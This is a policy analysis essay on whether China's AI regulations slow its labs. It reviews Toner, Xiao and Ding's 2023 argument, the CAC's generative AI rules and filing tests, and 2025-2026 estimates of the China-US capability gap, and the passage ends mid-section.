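# Do China's AI regulations slow its labs? The argument of Toner, Xiao and Ding and what followed

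## The June 2023 essay and the argument it made

China began regulating artificial intelligence (AI) before the United States did, and in more detail. Americans who ask whether those rules slow China's labs, the companies and institutes that build AI there, have mostly done so because of their own debate over regulation. Opponents of AI regulation in Washington have relied on the argument that if the United States regulates its AI industry, China will catch up or take the lead. That argument is weaker if Chinese labs already work under stricter rules than American ones. How much weaker depends on how far behind those labs are, and on whether the rules contribute to the gap.

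Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding gave an early version of this reply in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, an essay published in *Foreign Affairs* on 2 June 2023. Toner worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, and had spent a year in China studying its AI industry. She also sat on the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from 2021 to 2023, according to The Wire China's *Helen Toner on Setting the Rules for AI* (2024). Xiao was a political scientist at Columbia University. Ding, an assistant professor at George Washington University, writes a weekly newsletter of translated Chinese writing on AI.

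They wrote about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce their own. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Building and running an LLM takes a lot of compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. The most important Chinese regulator here is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which oversees the internet and writes and enforces most of the country's AI rules.

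### The warnings the authors were answering

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate subcommittee in favour of regulating AI. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes him as saying that government intervention "will be critical". Toner, Xiao and Ding nonetheless quote him in their first paragraph as making the race argument. The official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that he raised Chinese competition as a risk in the design of a regulator he supported. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability, test models for dangerous abilities before release and require independent audits. When Senator Peter Welch, who also wanted an agency, later asked what perils it might bring, Altman answered first that it could slow American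 industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and second that it could burden small companies.

Alexandr Wang had more at stake in the race itself. His company, Scale AI, manages the people who label and correct training data for AI developers, and it held lucrative government contracts, according to Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington’s AI whisperer*. In May 2023 Wang called the American position "relatively precarious". Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Says US Risks Losing AI Ammunition Edge to China* quotes him telling officials at a summit organised by Scale, "We’re risking America falling behind." As evidence, he cited spending of at least $1.6 billion on AI by the Chinese military in 2020.

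The third voice, Eric Schmidt, had run Google and then chaired a federal commission on AI and national security. In 2021 he said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." He distrusted technology regulation in general, and told Chang (2021), in *Facebook went ‘too far on the revenue side’*, that it is "always either too soon or too late". By April 2023 he opposed a proposed six-month pause in AI development, though he wanted talks on guardrails. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that a pause "will simply benefit China". His 2021 remark about China is a factual claim, and Toner, Xiao and Ding thought it was wrong.

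These warnings found a receptive audience. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that after ChatGPT's release, many in policy circles adopted the idea that whoever first built AI of human-level generality would gain lasting dominance. On that view, even briefly losing the lead could be irreversible.

### The argument in steps

Stripped of its examples, the reply runs as follows.

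1. Chinese LLMs trail American ones by years, and Chinese labs depend on research done elsewhere.
2. Chinese developers already face tighter political, regulatory and economic limits than their American counterparts.
3. So China is not poised to surge ahead, even if new rules did slow American labs, which they might not.
4. Without rules, the harms from today's AI will multiply and the dangers of later systems will go unchecked.

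Toner, Xiao and Ding conclude that fear of China should not stop the United States from regulating AI. Most of their evidence supports the first two steps of the argument.

### How far behind were Chinese labs?

The main figure in the essay came from conversations with Chinese AI researchers, who said that China's LLMs were at least two or three years behind the American state of the art. Toner, Xiao and Ding do not say how many researchers they asked or what measure those researchers had in mind.

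The measure matters because two of the three authors had recently published more flattering assessments. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. They picked the most significant ones by compute and number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). They recorded each model's developers, funding, data, hardware and test results, and interviewed researchers at leading labs, some of whom had worked on the models. In April 2023 they concluded that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the West. Their reasons included the models' size and the strong results of some on English-language tests. ERNIE 3.0, from the search company Baidu, had set a record on SuperGLUE, a standard test of language understanding.

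Ding gave a third estimate, between the other two, in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk* in the same month as the essay. He said that Chinese labs had taken one and a half to two years to match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

These estimates differ partly because they compare different things. The 26 models all date from before 2023 and were compared with GPT-3. By the time of the essay, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Ding told *Asterisk* that he had found nothing in the Chinese sample like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of using human feedback to make a model more helpful and less toxic. He considered that method a large part of the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, so a lab could match GPT-3 on tests and still be well short of ChatGPT. Even so, "at least two or three years" is at the pessimistic end of what Toner, Xiao and Ding's own work supported.

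Toner, Xiao and Ding supported their argument with examples of hype about Chinese models. In the summer of 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-sponsored institute, announced WuDao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. English-language coverage treated it as a sign that China was pulling ahead. But Ding and Xiao had shown that WuDao 2.0 was a family of models, with separate ones for language, images and combinations of the two. The language model came in versions with 11 billion and 198 billion parameters. No paper clearly described the full 1.75-trillion-parameter system, and its scores were hard to compare with GPT-3's because the developers prompted the model differently.

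Baidu showed only prerecorded examples at the launch of Ernie Bot, the supposed Chinese answer to ChatGPT. Early users found that it made mistakes in basic arithmetic and translation.

The last case is a survey paper. In August 2021 more than a hundred researchers at Stanford University wrote a long report on what they called foundation models, the class of AI that includes LLMs. Seven months later the Beijing Academy published a 200-page review of similar scope with nearly a hundred co-authors, and within weeks a Google researcher found that large parts came from other papers. Ding and Xiao count more than ten plagiarised sections. Chinese journalists suspected that senior staff had handed the writing to graduate students, with as little as a week for each section. The episode is good evidence of pressure to keep up, but we can learn very little from it about how well the institute could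 build models.

The case does illustrate dependence, the other half of the argument's first step. Toner, Xiao and Ding compared Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. If research slowed elsewhere, China's would probably slow too. This comparison supports their conclusion more strongly than any estimate of China's lag in years, because it means that an American slowdown would not automatically give China the lead.

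### Chips and the economy

Toner, Xiao and Ding gave several causes for the lag, starting with hardware. Chinese factories could only make chips several generations behind the best, so many labs relied on American designs. In their research, they had found 17 models that used chips from the American company Nvidia and only three that used Chinese chips.

They did not name the study behind those numbers, but the count matches Ding and Xiao's sample. Their table of 26 models lists Nvidia hardware for 16, and the text adds a seventeenth, Alibaba's PLUG. One of the 17, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, also used chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Three other models ran on Chinese processors alone: PanGu-α, Zidong Taichu and BaGuaLu. The table does not identify the chipmaker for the remaining six. The essay presents the count as covering LLMs, but the sample also includes image and video generators.

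Chinese labs' reliance on Nvidia exposed them to American export policy, but the evidence that they were already short of compute was mixed. Huawei stopped training PanGu-α early, after about 796 petaFLOP/s-days of computation (one petaFLOP/s-day is a quadrillion calculations a second for a day). GPT-3, a slightly smaller model, had taken about 3,650. Alibaba planned to train PLUG for 120 days but stopped after 35. However, Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, used 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, and ERNIE 3.0 Titan used about as much as GPT-3.

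The economy was the second cause. Growth had slowed, regulators had put the wider technology industry under scrutiny, and many Chinese startups were choosing to set up abroad and sell to foreigners. According to Toner, Xiao and Ding, they did so to attract foreign investment, escape Chinese regulation and get around American restrictions on Chinese companies. The essay thus presents regulation as a reason for founders to leave before it discusses AI rules. It gives no figures for how many left.

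### How rules were supposed to slow a lab

The remaining causes were limits on speech and the regulation of AI itself. In China the two overlap, but they affect labs at different points.

Censoring what an LLM produces is harder than censoring a search engine, which can block a list of pages, because an LLM composes new text on whatever subject the user raises. Nobody understands the inner workings of LLMs well enough to remove one topic cleanly, so a developer who wants to be sure of avoiding forbidden subjects has to block a good deal of harmless material too. Every developer gives up some usefulness this way, but a Chinese company gives up more because it faces far worse consequences for a mistake.

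One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that China's LLMs were not even allowed to count to ten, because they would have to say eight and nine. The state is sensitive about the number 89 because the Tiananmen Square protests took place in 1989, and a filter that blocked every allusion to them would also block counting. The remark was an anonymous joke, so it is not evidence that any product failed in this way. The observed cases are milder. Ernie Bot gave journalists canned answers about the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, and some users of XiaoIce, a chatbot spun out of Microsoft, told the authors that it had become less capable over time.

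Ding told *Asterisk* that Chinese companies have to do engineering work that OpenAI does not. Training can never make a model perfectly safe from the censor's point of view, he said, so they need a second stage that screens the finished output. He expected some companies to avoid the problem by selling to businesses instead of the public.

AI regulation turned these expectations into legal duties. The first set of rules took effect on 10 January 2023 and covered "deep synthesis", a Chinese official term for synthetic media. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) defines the term broadly enough to cover question-and-answer chatbots. Providers had to check users' identities, review both what users typed and what the system produced, and label text from services that imitate a human writer. Services able to sway public opinion had to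 go on record with the CAC, a process called filing, and undergo security assessments.

Toner, Xiao and Ding singled out the duty to "dispel rumors", which they took to mean that companies would be responsible for any output that went against the Communist Party line. The article containing that duty only requires a provider that discovers false information made with its service to correct it, keep records and report it. The political requirements are in other articles, which call for "the correct political direction" and action against "illegal or negative information".

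The CAC then released a draft of further rules for comment on 11 April 2023. Toner helped translate it as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). The draft required output to be "true and accurate" and to reflect the "Socialist Core Values". Providers would bear the legal responsibility of a content producer for whatever their systems generated. They would have to submit a security assessment before launch, and if a model produced something forbidden, they would have three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. Fines would be only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the authorities could also suspend the service.

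Toner, Xiao and Ding worried most about the article on training data. Developers would have to ensure the data's "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity", exclude anything that infringed intellectual property, and have consent or another legal basis for personal information. An LLM learns from enormous quantities of web text, which contains errors, fiction, propaganda and contradictory claims. No company could check all of it. The article would extend regulation from the product to the building of the model, and a lab that followed it strictly might have had to train on much less text.

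The April draft's coverage of research and development was open to interpretation. In the English translation, the draft applies to research and development as well as to public services, and the essay describes it that way. The Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering research and development only by those who go on to serve the public. Ding doubted that the data requirements would survive, but he expected the responsibility for political content to remain. He told *Asterisk* that Chinese drafts are often softened, and the CAC did soften this one in the Interim Measures of July 2023.

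Neither the January rules nor the April draft can have caused the lag of two or three years. The last model in Ding and Xiao's sample came out in November 2022, before the January rules took effect, and the April draft was not yet law when the essay appeared. Older censorship might have contributed to the lag, but Ding and Xiao did not test for that or compare labs under heavier and lighter regulation. In June 2023, the argument that AI regulation slowed Chinese labs was a forecast based on a reading of the rules and an understanding of how LLMs work.

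### What the conclusion needs

Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that China's approach to regulation looked so heavy-handed that it "could prove a real impediment". They presented it as one of several causes of China's lag in AI and did not try to say how much of the lag it would account for. They also allowed that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner". By early 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the release of DeepSeek-R1 had put China's models "squarely at the global frontier". Toner, Xiao and Ding objected to policy based on inflated estimates, as when American officials in the Cold War planned around a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

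The essay makes a claim about the capability gap (how many months or years the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones), a claim about its causes, and a recommendation for American law. The recommendation relies more on one of these claims than on the other.

A long American lead directly strengthens the argument, because the United States could lose some of it and still be ahead. If, for illustration, the lead were two years and regulation cut the pace of American progress by a fifth while China continued at full speed, the lead would last ten years. It would last longer if Chinese labs depend on foreign research to advance. A three-month lead would disappear in a little over a year under the same rules, and the argument would then rely much more on that dependence.

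The claim that regulation slows Chinese labs answers Schmidt and gives a reason to expect the gap to persist, but an opponent can accept it and reply that rules will hold back American labs too. Toner, Xiao and Ding saw this difficulty. They wrote that regulation "need not obstruct innovation" when carefully designed, and they objected to the Chinese design. The distinction is reasonable, because much of what burdens a Chinese lab had no counterpart in Altman's plan. Altman did tell the senators that society and governments should set the values that AI systems follow, but the licences, safety tests and audits he proposed included no duty to vouch for the truth of training data or to keep a chatbot to a party line. China's pre-launch assessment is the closest match, since it resembles the licence Altman asked for, and Toner, Xiao and Ding did not single it out as a burden.

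The recommendation could hold even if the United States had no lead over China, provided the harms of unregulated AI were serious enough or good rules slowed development only a little. Toner, Xiao and Ding believed both. They wanted legislation to give force to two existing federal documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. They left open who should enforce it, what outside auditors should do and who should be liable when things go wrong. Their only evidence that rules would not slow development much was that AI companies were themselves asking for them, but they needed little evidence on this point because China was two or three years behind.

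## The final rules of July 2023 and how strictly they were applied

The rules China adopted were milder than the draft that Toner, Xiao and Ding had read. The CAC and six other state bodies issued them on 10 July 2023 as the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, and they took effect on 15 August. The table compares them with Huang and colleagues' translation of the April draft.

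| Subject | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China; research and internal use exempt |
| Training data | Developers must "be able to ensure" its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | "Effective measures" to increase these qualities |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | "Effective measures" to make it more accurate and reliable |
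| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities; no deadline |
| Security assessment and filing | Every service for the public | Only services able to sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None of their own; penalties under other laws, or suspension |
| Support for the industry | One article | Three articles, covering shared computing resources and public training data among other things |

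The final rules may have narrowed the scope less than it appears. Sun and Zeng argue in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that the usual English translation of the draft is misleading, and that the Chinese text already applied only to those who served the public. The final text settled the question by explicitly exempting those who do not. A lab loses this exemption when it launches a chatbot to the public, and the duties on training data then also cover the model's pre-training.

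The new wording on data mattered more. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Matt Sheehan (2023) had called the draft's accuracy requirement "a potentially insurmountable hurdle". The final rules instead require companies to take measures to improve their data, which any company can show it has done.

The final rules kept political control, as Ding had expected. Providers are still responsible for output as its producers, and the rules added a duty to report forbidden output to the authorities.

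Sheehan told Henshall (2023), in *How China's New AI Rules Could Affect U.S. Companies*, that the retreat had two causes. The Chinese economy was weak, and researchers, government advisers and companies had concluded in a public debate that the draft would stifle innovation. According to Sun and Zeng, companies and lawyers doubted that anyone could verify data from the open internet, and seven Chinese scholars wanted security assessments only for services that could really sway the public, a limit that the final Article 17 adopts. The final rules also appear to reflect a wider set of interests, since the CAC released the draft alone but issued the final rules with other bodies, including the science and industry ministries, which are responsible for promoting AI.

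### From training data to launch

China already had a registry for algorithms, which the Carnegie Endowment traces to its 2021 rules on recommendation systems. Companies registered within ten working days after launch, so registration could not delay a launch. For generative AI, regulators added a second, much harder procedure, the filing proper, which public chatbots and image generators had to go through before launch. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reconstructed this procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, using official documents and interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The lawyers described the older algorithm registration as largely a formality.

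TC260, a committee on cybersecurity standards, published the detailed requirements in February 2024 in a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's national standard of the same title (2025) has been in force since 1 November 2025 and keeps the main thresholds. It is formally only recommended, but companies use it to prepare their filings. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

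A company first samples each source of training data before collecting anything, and rejects the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It repeats the check after collection and filters everything that remains. People then inspect at least 4,000 random items, of which 96% must be clean, and software inspects at least a tenth of the whole, of which 98% must be clean. The company also has to keep licences, contracts and collection records. Several lawyers told Bit Wise that regulators find these record-keeping and copyright rules hard to enforce.

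Next the company builds its tests. Both documents list 31 risks, starting with subversion, separatism and other offences against "socialist core values", followed by discrimination, commercial violations and violations of personal rights. The company needs at least 10,000 blocked keywords and at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer.

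Three tests follow, each with its own pass mark:

- On at least 1,000 questions from the general bank, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- On at least 300 questions from the forbidden list, the model must refuse at least 95%.
- On at least 300 questions from the harmless list, the model may refuse at most 5%.

The 90% mark applies to the model's unfiltered output. It is less lax than it sounds because the company can still run that output through the second-stage screen Ding described before users see it.

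On the smallest permitted samples, a chatbot can give up to 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass the first test. To pass the second, it must refuse at least 285 of 300 forbidden questions. To pass the third, it can refuse no more than 15 of 300 harmless ones. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the first two tests but fail the third, because it would refuse 285 more harmless questions than allowed.

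Toner, Xiao and Ding expected Chinese developers to block a good deal of harmless material to be safe, but the third test penalises this. The harmless questions must cover 13 topics, including China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs", where a nervous developer would be most tempted to block too much. If the bank covers the topics evenly, a sample of 300 will contain about 23 questions on history, so a filter that blocked the whole subject would fail.

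But the company writes the question bank. If it includes only the minimum of 20 history questions among the 500, a sample will contain about 12, and the same filter would probably pass. A filter that blocked two whole subjects would probably still fail. The test also counts only refusals, so a chatbot can recite the official position without it counting against the limit. A company that has to meet both refusal limits needs more precise filters than one that only has to block, so some of the burden that the essay described as lost usefulness becomes engineering work.

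In practice, the regulators seem to care more about the forbidden list. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, says that provincial offices of the CAC often want better results than the standard requires. It advises clients to show a refusal rate of at least 97% and to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, according to Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. At 97%, the lab in the example could answer at most nine forbidden questions instead of 15. NetEase has an interest in making compliance look difficult, but all the extra pressure it describes is towards refusing more.

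The company submits its self-assessment with its keyword list, test questions, service agreement and rules for labelling data. Under the 2024 document, it may admit to falling short on some points if it explains why and how it will fix them. It then opens test accounts for the provincial regulator, and officials or their contractors try the model themselves. If they are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, although the adjusting and retesting can go on for a long time.

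Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, as saying lawyers have observed that many companies now merely register their assessments with local offices. Sheehan, however, found that regulators withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Bit Wise's account supports Sheehan's finding, at least for public chatbots in 2024, because regulators tested those models before launch and could keep them offline.

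A company has to assess its model again after an "important" update. Neither document defines "important", which leaves much unclear for labs that release new versions every few months. Both call for an in-house assessment, which is much less of an obstacle than another round of government testing, but the Interim Measures also require companies to amend their filings when details change.

The 2025 standard dropped two of the more restrictive clauses from 2024. One barred companies from training on material that China blocks online. The other required anyone building on another company's model to choose one that was already on file, which seemed to rule out foreign open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) such as Meta's Llama. In a note to its 2026 translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that regulators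 can enforce the stricter measures that remain, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release models quickly.

### The case that the rules bind lightly

Zhang (2023) thinks the critics have misread the rules. *Chinese Regulators Give AI Firms a Helping Hand*, published in October 2023, predicted that Chinese regulation would help the country's AI companies in the short term. American companies were fighting lawsuits over copyright, privacy and defamation, and European ones faced the prospect of the EU's AI Act, while Chinese companies could expect lenient regulators and courts that followed the government's lead.

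Zhang's longer paper, *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, cites the essay by Toner, Xiao and Ding among the warnings she wants to correct. She argues that a law can work through the signals it sends as well as the penalties it imposes. On her reading, the Interim Measures signaled to investors, local governments and companies that Beijing wanted the industry to grow, and helped them coordinate. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little reason to hold them back. American export controls on chips and the economic slump gave it even less reason to do so. Zhang fears this leniency could end in accidents or even disasters, and she does not recommend it.

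One of her main pieces of evidence is weaker than it seems. The CAC cleared eight companies, including Baidu, to launch chatbots only two weeks after the rules took effect. But Baidu had unveiled Ernie Bot before the essay appeared in June, and the two weeks don't measure how long approval took, because they are counted from when the rules took effect, not from when any company started seeking approval.

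Her disagreement with Toner, Xiao and Ding is also narrower than it first appears. The University of Cologne's summary of her later work, *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, describes a "bifurcated approach" that combines strict control of information with industry-friendly regulation. Toner, Xiao and Ding expected the rules to hurt mainly because of that control of information. A Chinese lab could well be freer than OpenAI to train on copyrighted books but less free in what its chatbot may tell users about the 1989 Tiananmen protests.

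Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher who had spent a year studying AI governance in Beijing, told Henshall that the CAC enforces its rules "when the CAC wants to enforce them" and that companies are otherwise on "a pretty long leash". Much depends on a company's connections and whether it is on good terms with the government. Companies also expose flaws in each other's products in the hope that the regulator will act.

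Yet Huang thought the rules were making Chinese systems worse. He said that aggressive fine-tuning and filters that blocked anything remotely political had left their capabilities "significantly watered down". Jordan Schneider of the Center for a New American Security thought the problem was less difficult. He pointed out that American companies had already managed to keep their chatbots within the limits of acceptable speech at home, and he considered the Chinese task broadly similar.

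### What compliance cost

The strongest account of the burden came from L-squared, an anonymous technology worker in Beijing, who wrote *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* for ChinaTalk in late 2023. According to a news article cited in the report, registration could take two to three months. One employee quoted in the article was in touch with regulators almost three times a week. Someone handling registration at a software company told L-squared that regulators were still unclear about what they wanted.

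L-squared also found that the rules covered more companies than foreign readers assumed. "The public" could include a business customer's employees, so companies that sold only to other businesses also had to register, though usually on easier terms. Tools for a company's own staff seemed to be exempt. Of the 151 deep synthesis algorithms that the CAC listed in June and August 2023, 50 were for business customers. This undercuts Ding's expectation that companies could avoid the censorship problem by selling to businesses.

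Large firms accounted for 40% of those registrations, which L-squared took as early evidence that the system favoured companies with big compliance teams. That inference is shaky, because we cannot tell whether 40% is high without knowing what share of all AI developers are large. The figure also comes from the older algorithm registry, which Bit Wise's lawyers considered the easy part. A better reason to think that small companies suffer more is that they have to buy content moderation, which large ones build themselves. L-squared expected most small companies to pay Baidu, Tencent or another giant for it.

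In *AI in Chains*, also written for ChinaTalk, Qi pointed to another cost, that of training and certifying data labellers in-house, when Chinese companies commonly outsource labelling. She was writing about a draft of the technical requirements, and her larger claim that the rules could stall Chinese generative AI was a forecast.

By 2024 there was some evidence from the industry and the regulator that the rules burdened companies. In April, Alibaba publicly asked for looser control of training data, with more of the restrictions applied to output instead. A lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the number of filings and was thinking of reserving the full procedure for high-risk models. In August the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline filing and reduce companies' compliance costs, which suggests those costs were not trivial.

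Regulators' discretion makes punishment rarer, but it does not obviously make compliance easier. A company that knew it needed exactly 95% could stop there, but if its provincial office may ask for more and it cannot realistically challenge the decision in court, it has a reason to aim higher and block more. It also has to worry about consequences outside the filing system. iFlytek's shares fell 10% after its study tablet displayed text calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded" and "intolerant" for starting the Cultural Revolution. Flexible enforcement is probably a net benefit for Baidu or Alibaba, which have lawyers and a long relationship with the regulator. A startup waiting for its first approval faces most of the uncertainty but has little influence over the regulator.

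### Why the filing counts do not settle it

The CAC had recorded 64 generative AI services by the end of 2023, 302 by the end of 2024, 748 by the end of 2025 and 988 by 30 June 2026. It recorded 238 new filings in 2024, 446 in 2025 and 240 in the first half of 2026.

These numbers show that the CAC was not keeping generative AI off the market, but not how long applicants waited. The CAC publishes only successful filings, not pending or abandoned ones. At the 2025 rate of about 37 filings a month, the average wait would be one month with a steady queue of 37 applications and three months with a steady queue of 111, but the published total would rise equally fast in both cases.

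We can't assume that every model without approval was rejected. The Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models in May 2024, and about 45% had completed the approval process. Bit Wise notes that 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, and some of these may never have planned a public launch.

Even a long wait would have a limited effect on the capability gap. If filing delayed every Chinese model by three months, labs could keep training their next models in the meantime, so the gap between public models would widen by three months and then stay there. That is between a twelfth and an eighth of the two- to three-year lag given in the essay. The gap could grow further if labs lost revenue and the user feedback that Qi considered important for improving models, or if the data rules made the models worse. L-squared believed that compliance made Chinese models less helpful and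 less honest, but could not tell how much of the gap was due to compliance rather than to other factors such as talent.

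## Chinese labs catch up while the rules multiply, 2025 and 2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab that grew out of a hedge fund, released a reasoning model called R1 and let anyone download it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts the model 130 days behind the best public closed models at its release. OpenAI had released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, exactly 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. Less than two years before R1's release, Toner, Xiao and Ding had put the Chinese lag at no less than two or three years.

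The lag has probably shrunk less than a comparison of the essay with R1 suggests, because the essay's estimate of it was too high. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single index of capability. On that index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by more than 14. The best model when the essay appeared was GPT-4, released in March 2023, so on this measure a Chinese lab matched it within 14 months. The researchers whom Toner, Xiao and Ding consulted may have had more than test scores in mind.

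### How far behind in 2026

Estimates of how far Chinese labs lag in 2026 run from about three months to about eight. The longest comes from CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a comparison for cybersecurity alone in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
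|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the best American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Best open-weight with best closed models, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best public closed models, general index | About 3 months |

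To measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looks up the first day a public closed model reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The leading closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

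CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases relative to difficulty. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so the American model's odds of solving any given task were about 12 times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

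DeepSeek's own results looked much better. On the tests it chose to report, V4 was about level with American models only two months old, according to CAISI. (DeepSeek's paper still put the lag at "approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank.) The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 got 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test that asks models to rewrite software in another programming language, it got 44% against 78%.

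*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models lagging by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and its questions can leak into the training data. A Chinese model could therefore be three months behind on a general index and much further behind on unfamiliar work.

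Cybersecurity is one of the weaker areas. In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests, but Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar gap with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

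Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said that the gap had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March, as Business Today (2026) reported. This much-quoted verdict is based on scores rather than time, and a small difference in score can still take months to make up.

All these figures leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do, the gap between the labs is wider than the gap between their released models. Open-weight comparisons also leave out closed Chinese models, so they could make China look further behind than it is.

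### Sheehan's explanation

On any of these measures, Chinese labs came much closer than the essay had led readers to expect, while China kept adding rules. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations. The later ones cover labels on AI-generated content and psychological harm to users, among other things.

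Sheehan accepts that the rules hurt some companies. Pre-launch testing initially delayed some by several months, and others looked at the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial applications. He gives two reasons why the leading labs caught up anyway. The more important is that talent, capital and compute matter far more than policy. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers and equipment to build at scale.

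His other reason is that China issues narrow rules one problem at a time, revises them quickly and leaves the details to technical standards that companies help to write. Officials knew little about AI when they began these meetings with companies in 2022. They learned more over years of reviewing test results, and Sheehan says enforcement became "far more streamlined and reasonable".

The first reason fits one founder's account. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But Chinese founders have good reason not to complain about the CAC in public, so his silence on regulation is weak evidence that it wasn't a problem. The second reason is plausible, and the 2025 standard did drop some of the harshest clauses on training data. Data on waiting times would test it properly, but the CAC does not publish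 any.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can observe a China without these rules. Suppose the gap we measure, G, is the gap there would have been anyway, G₀, plus the delay the rules cause, C:

G = G₀ + C

We know only the total gap, G. We would see a three-month gap if the rules caused no delay and Chinese labs were three months behind for other reasons, but also if the rules delayed them by two months and they would otherwise have been one month behind. So the rules may have slowed Chinese labs even as they caught up. Sheehan does not say that regulation helped.

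If Chinese labs would not have overtaken American ones without the rules, then the rules cannot have delayed them by more than the current gap, which is about three months on Raschka's measure and eight on CAISI's. AI regulation could be holding China's best models back by years only if China would otherwise be ahead, which few people on either side of the American debate believe.

The ceiling applies only to the best model. If the rules drove ten weaker companies out of generative AI, the gap would stay the same unless one of them would have built a leading model, as DeepSeek did.

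### Training, launching and releasing abroad

The gap measures also leave out most of what the rules regulate. Under the Interim Measures, a lab has to file only when it launches a chatbot to the public in mainland China. It can train a model, use it internally and put the weights online for developers abroad without filing.

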